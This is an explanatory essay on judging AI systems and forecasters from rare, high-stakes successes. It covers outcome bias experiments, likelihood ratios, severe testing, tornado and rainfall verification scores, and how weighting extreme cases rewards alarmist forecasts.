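# Evaluating AI systems on rare, high-stakes tasks where a single success may mislead

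## What one success shows

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how reliably. Evaluators usually give the system many instances of a task, score each one (for example, 1 for a correctly classified image and 0 for an error), and combine the scores into a figure such as percentage accuracy. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe this pattern in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* and worry about it most where AI systems drive cars or diagnose patients, because failures there can be devastating.

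Some tasks never supply the volume. A rare, high-stakes task is one that seldom arises, or that people can seldom try, and on which failure is very costly. For example:

- Forecasting whether a hurricane will hit a particular city. A city may go many years between direct hits, and a false all-clear can cost lives.
- Proving an open conjecture in mathematics. Each conjecture is open only until somebody settles it, and an error that nobody notices passes into whatever others build on the result.
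- Diagnosing a rare disease. A hospital may see one such patient in several years, and treating the wrong illness may kill that patient.

The value of a single success on a rare, high-stakes task depends on what people want to learn from it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is for prediction, since anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will do acceptably on future cases. Burden therefore separates a system's performance, its score on a particular test, from its capability, the underlying property that produces the score. People can observe performance directly, but they have to infer capability. Burden's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. If it could beat a world champion and then lose to an amateur, it would be hard to say whether it was good at chess or to predict how its next game would go.

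### Right answers and good reasons

An answer can be good in two ways. Outcome quality is how well the answer matches what turns out to be true. Reasoning quality is how well the steps and evidence behind the answer support it, whatever the outcome. An answer can have both, either one, or neither.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | A physician weighs the symptoms and test results, names a rare disease, and a biopsy confirms it. | A forecaster with good data and a good model gives a storm a 90% chance of turning out to sea. It hits the city. |
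| Unsound reasoning | A system "proves" a conjecture with a step that does not follow. The conjecture happens to be true. | A forecaster expects no hurricane because none came last year. One comes. |

A grader who looks only at answers cannot tell the two cells in the success column apart. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier from the 2010s that was excellent at sorting pictures into categories such as "ship" and "horse" but had not learned to recognise either. It relied on the background or on a watermark naming the picture's source, neither of which would have helped it in the real world. A shortcut is a feature or method like this that gives the right result on the test cases without the ability the test is meant to measure.

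The opposite mistake is to reject a good system because of one bad result. On a task that comes up once in ten years, this could do just as much harm, since there may be no second case on which to test the system.

### Outcome bias

People struggle to judge the reasoning behind a decision separately from its outcome, even when they have all the information they need to do so. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this in five experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The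 students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

The decision was the same in both versions, and Baron and Hershey told the students to rate the quality of the thinking behind it. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap in ratings between success and failure averaged 0.70 points. They also asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias.

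Two of the later experiments are more relevant to judging a system because they concern trust in the decision-maker as well as the merit of one decision. In the fourth, 29 students also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. The students knew that the physician did not perform the operation and had no information they lacked. A good outcome still raised their prediction by 3.4 points on average. The effect was small, but it appeared among students who themselves believed that outcomes should not count.

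The fifth experiment included cases in which the better decision had the worse outcome. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. In some versions the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card is a reason to think the mystery deck is rich in red. So the classmate who lost both draws had chosen better than the classmate who won both. Of the 29 students who read about the two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

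The first experiment had only twenty students, but its result has since been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought that the outcome should count, so part of the gap may reflect their view of what makes a decision good rather than a mistake in applying it. The 44 participants who thought the outcome should not count provide cleaner evidence, though they are a small sample. Their gap was smaller, 1.71 against 0.96.

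Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey gave their raters everything the physician knew, so the outcome could add nothing about the quality of the decision. They argue that when a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, the outcome is a fair clue to how good the decision was. An evaluator who cannot inspect an AI system's reasoning is in that position, so a success should count as some evidence, and it is possible to work out how much.

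### How far one success should move belief

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be competent at a task or to rely on a shortcut. A competent system would pass the test 90% of the time, and a system relying on the shortcut would pass it 60% of the time. The system takes the test once and passes.

Suppose there are 200 such systems, of which 100 are competent. On average, 90 of the competent systems and 60 of the others will pass. A system that passes therefore has a 90/150, or 0.60, probability of being competent, up from 0.50 before the test.

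The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × (probability of a pass if competent ÷ probability of a pass if not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which turns even odds into odds of 3 to 2. An evaluator who began with a 0.10 probability that the system is competent would end at about 0.14.

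By the same arithmetic, a failure would have been more informative than the pass. Its ratio is 0.1/0.4, which lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. Even if the competent system passed every time, a single pass would raise the probability only to 0.625. But one success can be strong evidence if the shortcut usually fails the test. If the shortcut passed only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18, and one pass would raise the probability from 0.50 to about 0.95.

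Success is hard to interpret when events are rare, because a trivial rule is nearly always right about them. Suppose a hurricane hits a certain city in one season out of 50, a base rate of 2%. Someone who predicts "no hurricane" every year is right in 98% of seasons, and a correct all-clear gives even a perfect forecaster a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.98, about 1.02, over that rule. Forecasters therefore try to measure skill, which is success beyond what chance or a trivial rule would achieve on the same cases.

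Further passes would multiply the odds in the same way, as long as the trials were independent. The harder practical problem is obtaining the 0.9 and the 0.6. Both are invented here, and for a real task that people can seldom try, nobody is likely to have measured either. The 0.6 is harder to estimate because doing so requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, bases her account of evidence on that second number. Under her severity requirement, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed so well if it were false. For an AI system, this means that a passed test supports "the system has the ability" only if the system would probably have failed without the ability. In the worked example, a system using the shortcut would have failed 40% of the time, so the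 claim of competence has passed with a severity of only 0.4. Mayo (2023), in *Sensitivity and Severity*, calls a method unreliable if it errs more than half the time about a given type of claim. A test that passes 60% of the systems it should fail is unreliable by that standard. She adds that a good test must also let true claims pass, so an evaluator cannot achieve severity just by failing every system.

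A claim can be highly probable without having been severely tested. Mayo illustrates this with a lottery of a million tickets. The claim that a particular ticket will lose is almost certainly true, but nobody has tested it, because nothing in the evidence would reveal it if the ticket were the winner. An all-clear that rests only on the rarity of hurricanes is likewise probable but untested.

Mayo also thinks that a likelihood ratio alone can mislead, and both of her reasons apply to reports of a single AI success.

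One concerns selection. She describes a drug trial in which a researcher found no statistically significant benefit on ten different measures, then searched the data until some subgroup of patients seemed to benefit. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup alone can still appear to support a benefit. Similarly, suppose a developer tries a system on ten problems and announces one success. The ratio for the announced problem is still 1.5, but a shortcut that works 60% of the time would almost certainly succeed on at least one of the ten. A defender of likelihood ratios can answer this by treating "at least one success in ten" as the data, which lowers the ratio to almost exactly 1. That repair seems right, but it requires knowing about the other nine attempts, and an outsider who reads only the announcement doesn't.

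Her other reason is that a ratio compares only the explanations included in it. A white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it barely tests the 90% figure. The worked example has the same weakness. Suppose there is a third possible explanation, that the system saw the answer in its training data and would pass every time, and each explanation has a prior probability of one third. A pass then raises the probability of competence only from 0.33 to 0.36, and memorization becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.40.

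### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The main objection to severity is that it depends on alternatives the tester may never have imagined. This follows if a test is severe only when the claim would probably have failed in each of the ways it could be false.

Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, supports this point with an example from the history of physics. Newton's theory of gravitation passed most of its classical tests before anyone had conceived of general relativity. But general relativity predicts the same results for those tests, within the precision of the time. If Einstein was right and Newton wrong, Newton's theory would have passed anyway, so by Mayo's own definition the tests were not severe, whether or not anyone at the time could have known it. Roberts then explains how to construct such a rival to any high-level theory by supposing that the theory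 holds wherever people have looked but breaks down under some condition that has not yet occurred there. Similarly, an AI system could do well under every condition in the tests and fail under one that the testers did not include.

Mayo (2021), in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, answers a similar objection from the philosopher Alan Chalmers. She argues that a critic may not simply posit an unnamed rival that, by definition, agrees with whatever evidence turns up. A critic could use this move, which she calls a rigged hypothesis, against any claim, so a method that allowed it would never recognise a correct one. She also argues that evidence warrants only those parts of a theory that tests have severely probed. This fits the piecemeal inquiry she favours in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996), in which experimenters take one question at a time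 and learn from the particular errors they can rule out.

The charge of rigging does not seem to apply to Roberts's example, since general relativity was a definite theory that disagreed with Newton's about the orbit of Mercury. Retreating to the probed parts does answer the example, but Roberts reports that another philosopher, Larry Laudan, complained that this "balkanization" changes the subject. People wanted to know whether the theory was well supported, and they get an answer about many small hypotheses drawn from it.

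Tests that answer narrow questions are still useful for evaluating AI systems. A test can establish, for example, that a system did not reach its diagnosis by reading a hospital's label on the scan. But the hospital wants to know about the next patient, who may differ from the last one in a way that no test covered. So when a system has succeeded once at a rare, high-stakes task, evaluators need to find out whether the success was luck, meaning that chance or a trivial rule would often have done as well on the same case, whether the system used a shortcut, and whether it would succeed again on a new case where failure would do serious harm.

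## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Meteorologists have been trying to separate skill from luck in forecasts of rare events since 1884. That year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, begin with his figures:

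| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, an accuracy of 96.6%. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases, so someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. G. K. Gilbert pointed this out within months.

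Finley still had skill. He gave warning of 28 tornadoes with only 100 warnings, whereas the trivial rule never warns anybody. If he had distributed those 100 warnings at random over the 2,803 cases, about 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8, would have coincided with a tornado, so he got 15 times as many as expected by chance.

### Correcting for chance

Gilbert's comparison with random warnings leads to a general way of scoring skill. Call the hits a, the false alarms b, the misses c, the correct negatives d, and the total n. Someone who warned at random, but as often as the forecaster did, would on average get

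chance hits = (a + b)(a + c) ÷ n

chance correct negatives = (c + d)(b + d) ÷ n

For Finley these are 1.8 and 2,653.8. Chance therefore accounts for 2,655.6 of his 2,708 correct forecasts, which leaves 52.4 to credit to skill. A skill score divides this remainder by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

skill = (correct forecasts − correct by chance) ÷ (best possible − correct by chance)

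The Heidke score uses the same chance figure above and below the line. A perfect forecaster would have been right 2,803 times, which is 147.4 more than 2,655.6, so Finley's Heidke score is 52.4/147.4, or 0.36. In general,

Heidke = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

The Peirce score, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884, uses a different chance figure below the line. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 warnings, not 100. Someone who issued 51 warnings at random would have been right 2,702.9 times on average, so a perfect forecaster would have beaten chance by 100.1. Finley's Peirce score is 52.4/100.1, or 0.52. The algebra simplifies to

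Peirce = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d)

The Peirce score is the hit rate (the share of events that the forecaster predicted) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave a warning). For Finley's tornado forecasts it is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. A forecaster who never warns has 0 for both rates, and one who always warns has 1 for both, so both get a Peirce score of 0.

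### Ebert and Milne's three requirements

The philosophers Ebert and Milne set three requirements for scoring forecasts of rare and severe events, and they argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the literature that meets them.

A score must show whether a forecaster did better than chance. Accuracy doesn't show this, and F1, a common measure in machine learning equal to 2a/(2a + b + c), doesn't show it directly. Finley's F1 is 0.37, and random warnings at his rate would have averaged about 0.02. But on a test where half the cases are events, a system that flags half of all cases at random gets an F1 of about 0.5, so 0.37 would be worse than chance. Interpreting an F1 score therefore requires working out what guessing would have scored on the same test.

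A score must also have the right direction of fit, an idea Ebert and Milne take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. Forecasters are like the detective because they try to match their forecasts to the weather, so a score should hold the weather fixed and measure how much of it they predicted.

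The Peirce score holds the weather fixed, whereas the Clayton score, a/(a + b) − c/(c + d), holds the forecasts fixed, so a perfect Clayton score describes someone who could make the weather match the forecasts. Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent about what it holds fixed. It compares Finley with a forecaster who is always right, but it corrects that forecaster's result for chance as if he had issued Finley's 100 warnings.

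The last requirement is that a miss should count for more than a false alarm, since failing to predict a tornado is usually far worse than predicting one that never comes. Ebert and Milne illustrate this with two invented sets of forecasts:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Accuracy | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 98.8% | 0.619 | 0.823 |
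| Forecast B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 98.8% | 0.619 | 0.498 |

A does better than B only in the Peirce column. A missed one event and B missed five, though the comparison is not quite fair because A had 6 events to predict and B had 10. But even within a single record, the Peirce score weights misses more heavily than false alarms when events are rare. With Finley's 51 tornadoes and 2,752 quiet cases, each extra miss lowers his score by 1/51 and each extra false alarm by 1/2,752, so one miss lowers it as much as about 54 false alarms.

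### The cost of warning too often

That figure of 54 comes from how rare tornadoes were in Finley's data, not from how much harm they do. If tornadoes became half as common, a miss would lower the score as much as about 109 false alarms, even though tornadoes had become no more destructive.

The weighting also affects when a forecaster should give a warning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability q. A warning adds q to the expected number of hits, and each hit raises the Peirce score by 1 ÷ (number of events). It also adds 1 − q to the expected number of false alarms, and each false alarm lowers the score by 1 ÷ (number of non-events). A warning therefore raises the expected score whenever q is above the base rate. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, give the same rule for calibrated forecasts, whose stated probabilities match how often the event occurs.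 They still use the Peirce score as their main measure of yes-or-no forecasts of strong wind and heavy rain in south-eastern France.

At Finley's base rate of 1.8%, a forecaster who wanted a high Peirce score would issue a warning even when the chance of a tornado was only 2%, and 98% of the warnings issued at that level would be false. A hypothetical rival who caught 40 of the 51 tornadoes in the same three months, but issued 500 false alarms, would have a Peirce score of 0.60, better than Finley's 0.52. Yet 93% of the rival's warnings would be false. The Heidke score would rank Finley higher, at 0.36 to the rival's 0.11.

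Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004) note in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* that as events become rarer, a skilful forecaster's Peirce score approaches the hit rate alone, so the forecaster can raise it by warning more often. Extra warnings at random would lower the score, though, so the forecaster still needs some knowledge of when the risk is higher than usual.

Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and they consider this an advantage. They don't say how many false alarms are too many, but suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of event and on whether people keep trusting the forecasters. This question has mattered in US tornado forecasting. In 1887 the head of the Signal Corps, Adolphus Greely, believed that tornado predictions would do more harm than the tornadoes, and for many years US forecasters did not use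 the word "tornado".

If the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the event, the right score does too. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) explains that every score for yes-or-no forecasts has a probability threshold above which a forecaster who wants a good score should warn. Choosing a score therefore means choosing a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

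Ebert and Milne reanalyse *Verification of nearest-neighbours interpretations in avalanche forecasting*, a study by Heierli, Purves and colleagues. The study's method finds the past days most like today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. For the Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. For the Scottish data, the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. Two services with the same data and method would therefore issue different warnings if they used different scores to choose k. In the Swiss data, at least 70% of the forecasts of an avalanche were wrong at every value of k.

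### Scores for very rare events

Many scores also drift towards a fixed value as events become rarer, however good the forecasts are. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, showed this with 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They compared the UK Met Office's model with random forecasts and with a persistence rule, which predicts that the next six hours will be like the last six. They counted rainfall above a threshold as the event, then raised the threshold to make the event rarer. Accuracy rose towards 1 for all three methods, including the random one. The Peirce and Heidke scores of the Met Office model and the persistence rule fell towards 0, which is what random forecasts get at any threshold. That fall could give the impression that nobody can forecast extreme rain.

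Stephenson and colleagues looked instead at how quickly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. They assumed that for rare events the hit rate is roughly proportional to the base rate raised to some power δ. If events become ten times rarer and the forecaster issues a tenth as many warnings, the hit rate of random forecasts also falls to a tenth, so δ is 1. For the Met Office model δ was about 0.21, so its hit rate would fall by only about 40%. For persistence δ was about 0.48, so the hit rate would fall by two thirds.

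Their extreme dependency score turns this into a number that does not fade away. With p for the base rate and H for the hit rate,

extreme dependency score = 2 log p ÷ log(Hp) − 1

As events become rarer, this score approaches (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). It settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office model and about 0.35 for persistence, and was 0 for random forecasts.

The formula leaves out false alarms, so someone who warns every day gets a perfect 1. It also changes with the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson give an example with a hit rate of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, where the score drops from 0.59 to 0.34 merely because events become three times as common. They propose the extremal dependence index (EDI) to fix both faults. With F for the false-alarm rate,

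EDI = (log F − log H) ÷ (log F + log H)

In their example it stays at 0.67. They also offer a symmetric version, which gives the same result if the forecaster swaps the labels "event" and "non-event". The Peirce score and the EDI use only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so an evaluator can add events to a test without distorting either score, as long as the events and non-events selected are still typical of their kind.

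The EDI is a problem for Ebert and Milne's claim because it appears to meet their requirements. Random forecasts score 0 in a large sample. The EDI is calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate, both of which are conditional on the observed weather. It also scores Forecast A above Forecast B, at 0.92 to 0.80, and in Finley's record one miss lowers the score about as much as 16 false alarms.

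The journal reviewed Ebert and Milne's paper in public and required only minor revisions. One of the two referees, Ross Purves, was a co-author of the avalanche study. The revisions added F1 and a longer table of scores, but the table omits extremal dependence scores, the earliest of which was published in 2008. The published paper therefore makes a good case for the Peirce score over the Heidke score, but it does not show that the Peirce score is the only candidate.

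The EDI does not stop forecasters from warning too often, either. Finley scores 0.72, and the imagined rival with 500 false alarms scores 0.75. Ferro and Stephenson say evaluators should calculate the EDI only after recalibrating the forecasts, which means adjusting them until warnings are as frequent as events. They suggest reporting separately how miscalibrated the original forecasts were. An evaluator can recalibrate a system that outputs a probability or an amount of rain, but not one that, like Finley, says only yes or no.

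A falling Peirce score can still be informative. Ferro and Stephenson say that scores fade because it is hard to keep catching the same share of events as they become more extreme. Someone who depends on the warnings needs to know when the system misses most of these events. The Peirce score comes closer to showing this, while the EDI is better for comparing how well two systems hold up as events become rarer. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately would be more useful to most people than either score alone.

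### When there is only one event

Every score discussed so far works poorly when there has been only one event. Suppose a system that watches for a rare failure gives 2 false alarms in 100 quiet days, and then the failure occurs once. The system's Peirce score is 1/1 − 2/100, or 0.98, if it caught the failure, and 0/1 − 2/100, or −0.02, if it missed it.

The system's record on the 100 quiet days is the same whether it catches the one failure or misses it, so the day of the failure determines almost the whole score. A system that catches half of all such failures should have a Peirce score of 0.48, but a test with only one event can't produce that score. The system is equally likely to look nearly perfect or useless.

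The extremal dependence scores don't help with only one event. If the system caught the event, the extremal dependence index (EDI) is exactly 1, and would still be 1 with 50 false alarms. If the system missed it, the EDI is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of the hit rate, which is zero. The symmetric version is undefined either way, since it requires at least one hit, miss, false alarm and correct negative.

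The catch is still some evidence that the system does better than chance. A system that issued three warnings at random over the 101 days would have had only a 3/101 chance, about 3%, of catching the failure. If a competent system would catch it half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 17 in favour of competence over random warnings. But the same catch hardly distinguishes a system that catches 90% of failures from one that catches 50%, because that ratio is only 1.8. Any confidence interval for the hit rate would be very wide.

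### Three kinds of goodness

Much of the disagreement about scores comes from people wanting different things from a forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated three of them in 1993, in a scheme that Ebert and Milne summarise:

- Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgement, given the evidence.
- Quality is how well the forecast matches what happens.
- Value is how much the forecast helps people who use it to make decisions.

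A yes-or-no forecast can hardly be consistent, because a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a tornado has to say something else. Probability forecasts avoid this, and a proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. It is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q and states f, the expected score is

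q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

which is lowest when f = q. Take the city that a hurricane hits in one season out of 50. A forecaster who believes in the 2% base rate and says so expects a score of 0.0196. Saying 10% would give 0.0260.

If a hurricane has a 2% chance of striking, a forecaster who says 0% gets an expected Brier score of 0.0200, barely worse than the 0.0196 for saying 2%. The Brier score is proper, but it hardly penalizes a forecaster for ruling out a rare disaster. Stephenson and colleagues add that for reliable forecasts the score shrinks to zero as events become rarer. The logarithmic score, which Baggio and Muzy use alongside it, is much harsher. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who says 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the hurricane comes. That may be fitting when the stakes are high, but one event can then outweigh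 any number of good forecasts.

Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler treated forecast quality as a property of the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. For Finley, this is his table as shares of the total: 1.0% hits, 2.6% false alarms, 0.8% misses and 95.6% correct negatives. Since the shares add up to 100%, describing them fully takes three numbers, and any single score loses information. Two scores can therefore move in opposite directions without either being wrong. At Eskdalemuir, the Peirce score of the Met Office model fell as the rain became more extreme, while its odds ratio, ad/bc, rose.

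The same table can be split by weather or by forecast. By weather, 55% of tornadoes and 2.6% of quiet cases had a warning. By forecast, a tornado followed 28% of warnings and 0.9% of all-clears. Ebert and Milne think the 28% has the wrong direction of fit and should not even break a tie between two forecasters. That seems reasonable when measuring skill, but a family that has just received a warning needs to know the 28%, because it is the chance that a tornado will follow.

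A warning's value to a household depends on how the cost of sheltering compares with the damage it would prevent. Suppose sheltering costs $100 and prevents all the damage a tornado would do. If the damage would be $1,000, the expected loss without shelter is $280 after a warning and about $9 after an all-clear, so the household should shelter only when Finley warns. If the damage would be $200, the household should never shelter, because the expected loss is only $56 even after a warning. If the damage would be $50,000, it should always shelter, because the expected loss is about $425 even after an all-clear. Finley's forecasts have the same quality for all three households, but they have value only for the first, because only its decision depends on the forecast.

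None of the three kinds of goodness is the same as reasoning quality. Consistency comes closest, but a forecaster can honestly report a judgement that rests on a bad argument. Quality depends only on pairs of forecasts and outcomes, so a forecaster who studies wind and moisture gets the same score as one who issues the same warnings from a rule of thumb that happened to work that spring. A long record can show that a forecaster was not merely lucky, since luck rarely produces 15 times the number of hits expected by chance, but it cannot show why any one warning was right.

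## Judging forecasts by the disasters that happened

People often judge forecasters by whether they predicted a disaster that happened, and rarely review their whole records. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, much of the attention went to economists who had predicted it, and people credited them with superior ability. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put scientists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 the court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, though Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

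In both examples, people judged forecasters only on a case where disaster struck. Someone who always predicts disaster does very well on such cases. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way have to choose between giving honest probabilities and looking good afterwards, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

### How an alarmist gets a perfect score

Suppose a city has storm forecasts for 1,000 days. On 30 of those days the chance of a storm is 0.3, and 9 of them bring one. The other 970 days carry no risk and bring no storms. Here are the Brier scores of four forecasters, with lower scores being better:

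| Forecaster | Storm days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: says 0.3 on the 30 risky days and 0 on the rest | 0.49 | 0.0063 |
| Base rate: says 0.009 every day | 0.98 | 0.0089 |
| Exaggerator: says 1 on the 30 risky days and 0 on the rest | 0 | 0.021 |
| Alarmist: says 1 every day | 0 | 0.991 |

The honest forecaster's error is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, on each storm day and 0.3², or 0.09, on each of the 21 risky days without a storm. The average over all 1,000 days is (9 × 0.49 + 21 × 0.09)/1,000, or 0.0063. The alarmist makes no error on the 9 storm days and the largest possible error on the other 991.

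Over all days, the honest forecaster scores best of the four and the alarmist scores by far the worst. On storm days alone, the alarmist gets a perfect score, and so does the exaggerator, who knows which days are dangerous but overstates the danger. A test that uses only storm days therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who has knowledge from one who has none.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why this encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of an extreme event gets the credit if it happens and faces no penalty if it doesn't, because nobody then evaluates the forecast.

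It might seem fairer to score every day but count the storm days more heavily. This has the same fault in a milder form. Suppose each storm day counts w times as much as a quiet day. A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is q, and states f, expects a penalty of

wq(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

which is lowest when

f = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

If storm days count ten times as much as other days in the score, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 0.3 does best by reporting 0.81. Lerch and colleagues give the general result, for forecasts of amounts as well as yes-or-no events. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their honest probabilities by the same weight and rescaling them to add up to 1.

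Selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome avoids this problem. Storms came on 9 of the 30 days when the honest forecaster gave a 30% chance of one, which matches the forecast. They came on only 9 of the 1,000 days when the alarmist was certain of one, or 0.9%. An evaluator who wants to examine only dramatic cases can therefore look at all the dramatic forecasts, including those that no disaster followed.

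### Why perfect forecasts seem to underestimate extremes

Lerch and colleagues show in a simulation that even a perfect forecaster can lose to a foolish one on extreme cases. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance and a random part that nobody can know. The outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, of which the knowable part supplies one third. The perfect forecaster knows this part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average and always forecasts 0. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors were:

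| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist also beat the perfect forecaster on the extreme cases when both stated full probability distributions and Lerch and colleagues used the logarithmic score, where lower is better. The extremist scored 1.88 and the perfect forecaster 2.30. Over all cases, however, the extremist scored 5.90 and the perfect forecaster 1.22.

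This happens because a large part of an extreme outcome usually comes from the random part. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages a third of that, 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The perfect forecast's shortfall grows with the outcome, averaging 2 when the outcome is 3. So if someone collects the most extreme events and finds that a system underestimated them, and the worst ones most, this alone does not show that anything is wrong with the system.

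The size of the effect depends on how predictable the events are. When the knowable part accounts for nearly all of the variation, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields such as economics and seismology, where even good forecasters can explain little of what happens.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real economic forecasts. They compared four statistical models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, one quarter and four quarters ahead, from 1985 to mid-2011. A simple model predicted each quarter from the previous few and assumed that the economy's volatility was constant. A more flexible version let the volatility and the other parameters change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible version beat the simple one in all eight comparisons (two variables, two horizons and two scores).

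They then kept only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, about 10% of the total. On these quarters alone, the simple model beat the flexible one in all eight comparisons. All four models also looked better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense because the current-quarter forecasts used more recent data.

### Weighting the question instead of the outcome

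An evaluator may still have good reason to care more about extremes. A hospital preparing for heatwaves, for example, doesn't need to know whether a model can tell 12°C from 14°C. As a solution, Lerch and colleagues discuss weighting the question the forecaster answers rather than the outcome.

They start from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to amounts such as temperature. A full temperature forecast gives an answer to many yes-or-no questions. Will the temperature be at most 20°C? At most 21°C? The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all of these questions. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives some questions more weight than others:

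twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

- z is the temperature that the question asks about.
- F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower.
- y is the temperature that actually occurs.
- 1{y ≤ z} is the right answer to the question. It equals 1 if the temperature was z or lower and 0 if it was higher.
- The squared difference is the Brier score for that question.
- w(z) is the weight on the question. To consider only extreme heat, an evaluator could set it to 1 for temperatures of 40°C and above and 0 for the rest.
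- The integral adds up the results over all values of z.

As a rough example, suppose forecasters are asked only whether the temperature will exceed 40°C, 41°C and 42°C. An honest forecaster gives chances of 20%, 10% and 0%. An alarmist gives 100% for all three.

If the day reaches 41.5°C, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.8² + 0.9² + 0² = 1.45 and the alarmist's is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the alarmist scores better. If the day reaches only 35°C, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.05 and the alarmist's is 3. If the honest probabilities are right, the honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.25 and the alarmist's is 2.7.

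Mild days still count toward the score, because a forecaster who predicts extreme heat on a mild day gets the heavily weighted questions wrong. The score stays proper because the evaluator chooses the weights before knowing the outcome and applies them every day.

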